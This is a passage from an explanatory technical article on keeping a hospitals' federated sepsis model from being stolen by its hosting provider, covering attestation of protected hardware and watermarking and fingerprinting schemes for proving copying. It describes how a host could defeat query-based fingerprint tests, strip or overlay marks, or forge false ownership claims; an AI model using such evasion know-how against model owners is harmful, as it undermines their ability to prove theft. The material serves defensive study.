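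Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to resist attacks requiring physical access. Both companies had said so beforehand, so the description is fair, but it is a less satisfactory answer for customers who bought "confidential" computing to keep their data from the cloud company. A better chip is also unlikely to arrive soon. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, says that a real fix requires redesigning the processor's memory encryption and that it is unrealistic to wait for this.

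Protected memory still greatly reduces the number of people who could steal the model. Suppose 200 of the host's employees can administer its servers remotely, ten can open a server, and each has a 0.1% chance of turning dishonest in a given year (all invented figures). Without protection, the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

For the ten who can open a server, it is about 1%. A thief among the ten would also need the right skills and have to find the right machine. But this calculation applies only to employees acting on their own. If the company's management decides to steal the model, it can send whomever it likes.

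### Evidence of where a machine stands

In response to BadRAM, a 2024 attack, AMD has added some protection against physical attacks to its processors. Its current firmware checks the memory modules when the server starts, and the result appears in the attestation report, so a broker can insist on it. The check is worth requiring, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM exposed the hardware despite the fixes Intel and AMD made after BadRAM.

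The other replies leave the chip as it is and rely on evidence that it is somewhere safe. Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a server started. On a rented server, the TPM can be a chip on the motherboard or a virtual version supplied by the cloud company, and the company issues its certificate. The protocol ties the two together, so a host cannot combine a report from a machine in a garage with TPM evidence from a machine in a data centre. They proved this property formally and built the system on Intel machines in Google's cloud. They say that AMD's processors do not yet record enough about a running machine to support it.

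TEE Anchor needs no TPM. Every chip has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the vendor's certificates. The organisation that manages the servers signs a certificate for each of its chips. A broker first checks the attestation report in the usual way, then looks for a certificate with the same identifier. It rejects reports from any other chip. It also rejects reports forged with a signing key stolen from another chip, because the vendor's certificate links the key to that chip. If the organisation sells a server or suspects tampering, it can revoke the chip's certificate without waiting for the vendor.

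In Sakurai's tests on an Intel machine, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The TPM evidence in Proof of Cloud takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, but the hospitals would hardly notice that delay at the start of a service that runs for weeks. TEE Anchor's coverage of both Intel and AMD matters more to them.

AMD can give a registered cloud company's machines a signing key, which shows that a report came from that company. Similarly, Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a server's owner vouch for it with a signature, but they work only with Intel's chips. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members may witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags to it, and they vote on each addition to the register.

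### When the host is the suspect

Whether such evidence helps depends on who might steal the model:

| Possible thief | Does the host's endorsement of its machines help? |
|---|---|
| An outsider posing as the host | Yes |
| A small host that rents from a large cloud | Yes, if the large cloud signs |
| A technician in the host's data centre | No |
| The host company itself | No |

Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines and makes the organisation responsible for guarding them. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, reasoning that a cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. A certificate signed by the host proves that the host has the server, and it remains accurate even if the host then opens the server. It therefore does not protect the hospitals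 from the host they are worried about.

The approach is more promising when the host is small. A cheap seller on a marketplace, or a firm like Fireworks that rents some of its machines from another cloud, may have strong reasons to want a client's model and little reputation to lose. If it runs the hospitals' service on a large cloud's protected machines, it controls the software but has no physical access to the hardware. The large cloud has that access but probably has little interest in a sepsis model. Proof of Cloud lets the hospitals verify that the small host is running the service on the large cloud and not on its own server. The two companies could still collude, as with secret sharing between two clouds, but neither could easily get the parameters by itself.

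The hospitals might try to achieve the same separation by placing their own server in the host's building. TEE Anchor would let them certify it themselves, as would Intel's scheme if the server had an Intel processor. However, the certificate would prove only that they own the server, and the host's staff could still open it. A locked cage with cameras, controlled by the hospitals, would protect the server better than the certificate would.

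Of these replies, only the Proof of Cloud Alliance's register has people other than the host look at the machine. A witness can confirm that the chip was in a particular data centre on a particular day, and a tamper-evident tag may show that somebody has moved or opened the server since. These checks make it harder for the host to attack the machine physically in secret. But the tag only helps if someone inspects it, and the host controls who can enter the building to do so.

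## Proving afterwards that a model was copied

A host that attacks its own hardware may obtain the parameters despite attestation. If a new sepsis service then comes onto the market, the hospitals need evidence that it runs a copy of their model. Similar predictions are not enough, because any two good sepsis models will agree on most patients.

The evidence can be a watermark, which the owner deliberately puts into the model, or a fingerprint, a trait the model has anyway. Either can lie in the parameters or in the answers:

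| | Read from the parameters | Read through queries |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A hidden string of bits | Chosen answers to secret inputs |
| Fingerprint | Numerical patterns left by training | Answers typical of this model |

The hospitals need the suspect's parameter file to read a mark in it. They could get the file if somebody had published the copy, but a rival that only sells predictions keeps the file private. The hospitals would then have to query the rival's model first and hope that the results persuade a court to order access to the parameters.

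### A hidden string of bits

*When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for marking parameters. The owner secretly selects some parameters and computes several combinations of them with a secret function, called a projection. Each combination yields one bit, and the owner trains the model until the bits match a string it has chosen.

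Suppose the hospitals select four parameters, 0.44, −0.20, 0.31 and −0.12, and want the string 010. For each bit they add some of the parameters and subtract the others. A positive total counts as 1 and a negative total as 0. At first the string is 110, but training then moves 0.44 to 0.40 and 0.31 to 0.35:

| Secret signs | Total before | Bit | Total after | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + − − | 0.05 | 1 | −0.03 | 0 |
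| + − + − | 1.07 | 1 | 1.07 | 1 |
| − + + − | −0.21 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |

Training makes such changes because the owner adds a penalty for wrong bits to the usual measure of error:

$$E = E_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j \max(\mu - t_j s_j,\ 0)$$

Here s_j is the total for bit j, and t_j is +1 if the bit should be 1 and −1 if it should be 0. The penalty is zero once s_j has the correct sign and is at least μ from zero. The factor λ sets the weight of the mark relative to accurate predictions.

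To check a suspect file, the hospitals apply the same selection and signs and compare the bits. An unrelated model should match each bit half the time, so it would match all of a 42-bit string about once in 4.4 trillion cases.

### Secret inputs with chosen answers

A watermark that works through queries uses a trigger set, a list of secret inputs for which the owner trains the model to give prearranged answers. Suppose the sepsis service sorts patients into ten risk bands. The hospitals invent 100 records with combinations of readings that no real patient would have, draw a band at random for each, and add them to the training data. A copy of the model will repeat most of these answers, while an unrelated model should match only about ten. The chance that it matches 60 or more is

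$$\sum_{i=60}^{100} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.1^{i}\; 0.9^{100-i} \approx 2 \times 10^{-34}$$

If a rival's service matched 60 triggers, the matches would therefore be almost impossible to explain as a coincidence, even though 40 of its answers were wrong.

The calculation assumes that an unrelated model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each trigger and that the triggers are independent. A court or arbiter could reasonably question both assumptions. If the 100 triggers were really ten records with nine slight variations of each, a model that matched one would probably match the whole group. The result would then be equivalent to six matches out of ten, which happens by chance about once in 7,000 cases. If the service returned only "high" or "low", an unrelated model would match half the triggers on average and reach 60 about once in 35 cases, so the hospitals would need about 80 matches for a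 convincing result. If they had chosen answers that a doctor would expect, an honest competitor's model would match nearly all of them.

The accuser may also be dishonest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) showed that an accuser can search for inputs that lead independently trained models to the same wrong answer, then present them as evidence against models that nobody stole. The formula would still give a tiny probability because it assumes a one-in-ten chance of a match on each trigger, when the true chance would be far higher. An arbiter can test this assumption by trying the triggers on several sepsis models that certainly have no connection to the hospitals. The assumption looks reasonable if those models match on about ten triggers, but if they match on 50, the triggers can't prove that a model was copied.

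### Several owners in one model

Someone has to embed the watermark in a federated model during or after training. In *WAFFLE* (2020), an early design, the model owner does this and has to make triggers without access to the participants' data. This design doesn't work if homomorphic encryption hides the model from the aggregator. *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) therefore has a participant embed the watermark.

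*FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021) lets every participant embed its own string of bits and its own triggers in the model, and keep both secret from the others. Each participant can then prove by itself that a suspect model came from the federation.

These marks have to survive averaging. Suppose the total for one of Hospital A's bits is 0.05 and A wants it below zero. In one round, A lowers the total by 0.08 on its own machine, while B and C leave it unchanged. A has a tenth of the records, so after averaging, the shared total falls by only 0.008, to 0.042. The next round starts from 0.042, and if A lowers its own total by the same amount each time, the bit flips in the seventh round.

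Participants can also push against each other. If K participants embed N bits each in M parameters, all the bits can fit as long as KN is no greater than M. Beyond that, Li and colleagues prove that some setting of the parameters still gets at least this proportion right:

$$\frac{KN + M}{2KN}$$

This counts M bits as correct by design and half of the rest as correct by chance. With ten participants, 100 bits each and 600 parameters, it comes to 80%.

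Li and colleagues put their marks in the parameters that rescale each unit's output, because marks there survived tampering best. If the sepsis network had one such parameter for each of its 128 hidden units, each hospital could have 42 bits. That would be just enough, since Li and colleagues say each participant needs more than 40.

In the experiments, 5 to 20 participants trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, and the language model DistilBERT. Nearly all the bits could be read as long as the model had enough available parameters to hold them. When five participants each put 400 bits into AlexNet's 896 available parameters, 75% of the bits were still correct, and the probability of this happening by chance is about 10⁻²⁴. The image classifiers gave the chosen answers to 97.6% to 99.9% of the triggers. The marks lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

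Averaging sometimes weakened the triggers. Some federations discard unusual updates to guard against sabotage, and a participant that is teaching the model strange answers sends unusual updates. With one such method, the share of triggers that worked fell from 99% to 63%. That is still overwhelming evidence of copying when there are ten possible answers, but much weaker evidence when there are two.

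A participant's mark shows that it took part in the training, but not how much it contributed. Li and colleagues found that participants who sent back fake updates could read only about half their bits correctly, as expected by chance. But Hospital A with its 100 records and Hospital C with its 600 might both read every bit correctly, so the marks would not help them divide the income.

*Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) adds the useful requirement that if an attacker erases one participant's mark, the others should be able to restore that participant's proof of ownership. *FLClear* (2025) replaced the string of bits with a picture that the owner reconstructs from the model. An arbiter can check both the picture and a similarity score. None of the attempted forgeries succeeded. A recognisable logo is probably easier to explain to a judge than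 a binomial sum, although someone still has to decide how blurred the logo can be and still count as proof.

### When the host is the suspect

Most federated schemes are meant to catch a dishonest participant or a later user of the model. Whether they also work against the server that hosts the model depends largely on who knows the secret.

FedIPR suits the hospitals' case best. It assumes that the parties to the training follow the protocol but may try to learn private information from what they see, and that an outsider later copies the model and tries to remove the marks. A host could be that outsider. After 50 passes of further training, all the bits in the rescaling parameters were still readable and over 90% of the triggers still worked. Over 90% also worked after the researchers deleted up to 60% of the network's parameters. Forged triggers, generated from another model, matched only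 9% to 11% of the time. However, the researchers did not search for the transferable inputs that Liu and Zhang describe, so the test gives little evidence of whether a determined false accuser would fail.

*FedRight* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a fingerprint, so it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It relies on a trusted aggregator, which takes images unrelated to the training data, such as faces for a model that reads digits, and alters them slightly until the model puts them in chosen classes. The aggregator also trains a small detector to recognise the pattern of probabilities that the model gives for these images. In tests of nine image classifiers on three datasets, with five participants, the detector was 100% accurate on the protected models and 8.8% to 18.4% accurate on others with the same architecture and training data. This comparison is demanding because an innocent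 rival would rarely have the same data. Further training of the protected models reduced the detector's accuracy by 19.5% at worst.

If the aggregator later hosts the service, FedRight gives the suspect the secret images. The method could work against a host that had no part in the training, but the detector needs the probability of every class, and a thief's service might return only the most likely class.

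*FedCIP* (Liang and Wang, 2023) aims to identify a participant who repeatedly leaks the model during training. The aggregator may be curious about the data, but it only averages, so the scheme is compatible with secure aggregation. Only some participants take part in each training cycle, and they embed new marks each time, so the marks in a leaked copy show which cycle it came from and therefore who could have had it. With five of ten participants in each cycle, Liang and Wang estimate that four leaks will identify the leaker, because 10 × 0.5⁴ is less than one. This is slightly optimistic, because if the leaker is in all four groups and the other places are filled at random, at least one innocent participant will also be in all four about a third of the time.

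Tests on small image classifiers recovered 99% to 100% of the marks, and 50 rounds of further training removed none. But this way of tracing fails for a host, because it receives only the finished model, which has the same final-cycle mark as the hospitals' copies.

| Scheme | Who holds the secret | Main suspect | Use against a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WAFFLE* | Model owner | Participants | Yes, if the host did not embed the mark |
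| FedIPR | Each participant | Outside copier | Yes |
| FedRight | Aggregator | Participants and later users | Yes, if the host was not the aggregator |
| FedCIP | Participants | A participant who leaks repeatedly | Proves origin, but does not single out the host |

Even with a suitable scheme, the hospitals should never test their triggers on their own service while it runs on a host that can read the queries, because the host would then have the triggers.

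### A different mark for each host

Suppose the hospitals hire two hosts, in case one goes down. If both hosts receive the same file, the hospitals can't tell from a pirated copy which one leaked it. They could if each host's copy were marked differently.

*FedTracker* (2022) applied this idea to participants, with a shared watermark to prove ownership and an individual mark for each recipient. But reading the individual marks required access to the suspect model's parameters. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced individual marks for language models that the owner can read through queries. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, with 4,096 numbers per word in Llama-2-7B. The aggregator trains one list so that its word triggers a chosen response. It then assigns that list to a different word in each participant's copy, which requires no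 further training. Each copy gives the response only when a query contains that copy's trigger word. In tests, the method identified the copies almost 100% of the time and usually reduced the model's performance by no more than 1% to 2%. *FedOT* (2026) puts individual marks into federated image generators, so that a generated picture can reveal which participant's copy made it.

Both designs assume a trusted aggregator and untrusted participants. The hospitals could take over the aggregator's role and treat the hosts as the participants, but Zhao and colleagues also assume that the recipients know nothing about the marks and don't cooperate with each other. Two hosts that compared their copies would see exactly where the copies differed.

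A host could also reply that the hospitals leaked the copy themselves, since they made it. The hospitals' case would be stronger if an independent company marked each copy, sent it straight to the host in encrypted form and deleted its own copy. An unmarked pirated copy might have come from one of the hospitals, from the aggregator, or from a host that had removed the mark. Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark, but the company's chief executive did not say whether it helped to identify the leaker.

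### Fingerprints of large language models

In at least one clear case, queries have exposed a copied language model. In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V released it without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model they had built it on. Other people compared the two models' answers, and the developers withdrew Llama3-V. They do not seem to have prepared for such a test, but a careful thief would.

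In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) examined a host that prepares for the owner's test. The host has the parameters, sells access to the model and knows how the owner's method works, but doesn't know the owner's secret. They tried ten published fingerprinting schemes, using "fingerprint" for both deliberate marks and natural traits. Most of the schemes had survived ordinary fine-tuning. For eight of them, all of the owner's test queries failed. For the other two, 94% failed with EditMF and 65% with DSWatermark. The service remained useful to ordinary customers.

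The schemes failed because the host controls what its service returns. Many depend on an exact phrase in the reply, and others use queries so odd that the host can recognise them. Still, a 94% failure rate leaves six matches in 100, which could be evidence of copying. If an unrelated model gave each expected answer only once in 1,000 tries, six matches in 100 would occur by chance about once in a billion cases.

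The hospitals' triggers have the same weakness, because a host could easily recognise records that no real patient would have. Normal-looking records would be harder to spot, but a real patient might then resemble one and get a deliberately wrong risk estimate. For a medical model, that is a strong argument for relying on marks in the parameters, or on fingerprints, which don't change any answers.

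*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) found in tests that a thief who knew the secret prompts could escape detection completely, but that nearly all the copies remained detectable when the thief knew only the general method. The hospitals should therefore use only some of their triggers when they first investigate a rival and keep the rest secret for the arbiter.

A host that manipulates its answers gains nothing once a court has ordered it to hand over the file. *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint that the owner reads from a language model's parameters. Its authors tested it on 65 models from seven families, using LeafBench, a collection that, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), includes fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions of public models. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models, the three methods recognised these shares of the related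 ones:

| Fingerprint | Related models recognised |
|---|---|
| *SELF* | 97.9% |
| HuRef-ICS | 88.8% |
| REEF | 62.7% |

The new method missed a model whose makers had mixed in only a little of the original. It also has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so an owner who checked 200 unrelated models would expect two false matches. A match is therefore enough to suspect copying but not to prove it, and should lead to a closer look at training records and other evidence.

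### When the thief has a mark too

A thief can add its own watermark to the stolen model and claim to be the owner. If the host did this with the sepsis model, both sides could show an arbiter a valid watermark.

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests asking each side for its original model. The hospitals can produce a version with no marks and one with only their own mark. The host started from a marked copy, so every version it can produce should still contain the hospitals' mark. This works only if the host hasn't removed that mark.

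A host might instead train a new network on the stolen model's outputs. Triggers can survive this, but a string of bits in the parameters would not. *DeepTracer* (2025) tested a case in which a thief added a second mark and then copied the model through queries. Afterwards, the owner's mark worked in 95% to 100% of cases on three image datasets, while the thief's worked in 11%, 10% and 1%, about the rate expected by chance. The thief had the original training data, which the host of a federated model normally would not have.

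The hospitals can also register their mark, without revealing it, before they upload the model. They compute a hash of the mark, the secret key, the test, the threshold for a match and a long random number, and have an independent service record the hash with the date. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the other contents and checking the guess against the hash. In a dispute, the hospitals give the originals to an auditor, who computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the hospitals cannot have invented the mark or adjusted the threshold after seeing the suspect's model.

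*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends this procedure but warns that an earlier date alone does not settle ownership. The auditor should also look at training records, signed files and licences. If both sides' watermarks pass, the result is inconclusive.

*FIT-Print* (2025) shows why an early registration date is not enough to prove that a model was copied. A dishonest developer can register a fingerprint that fits many models, wait for someone else to release one of them, and claim it. The paper proposes requiring the fingerprint to produce a specific pattern fixed in advance, which is harder to achieve on an unrelated model. The arbiter's test on unrelated models should also help, because a fingerprint that fits many models will probably fit some of those too.

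*iSeal* (2025) raises a similar objection to fingerprints that an owner extracts after training: anyone who can query the model can extract similar features and claim to own the model. The hospitals would do better to embed a secret during training and register it.

### Whether marks deter a host

A mark can make stealing the parameters riskier for the host only if the hospitals get a chance to examine the copy, and it cannot prevent the host from making one.

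With the invented figures from earlier, stealing the sepsis model pays for a small hosting firm if its chance of discovery is below 1 in 5, and for a cloud giant if it is below 1 in 2,500. Suppose the firm sells predictions from its copy. If the hospitals have a 30% chance of noticing the service and a 90% chance of then proving the theft, the chance of discovery is

0.3 × 0.9 = 27%,

and the firm should leave the model alone. If it uses the copy only in its own health business, the hospitals may have a 1% chance of ever sending it a query. The chance of discovery is then 0.9%, and the theft pays. The giant would still be taking too great a risk. But if a host can defeat the hospitals' triggers as thoroughly as Nasery and colleagues defeated most of the schemes they tried, the 90% falls towards zero and even open sales become attractive.

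The hospitals would have a better chance of proving that the host copied their model if their contract let them audit the parameters of any sepsis model that the host or its subsidiaries use. An auditor with those parameters could look for the registered string of bits without sending the model any triggers. The host might hide the model from the auditor, but its own doctors and technicians would know about it, and any of them could report it.
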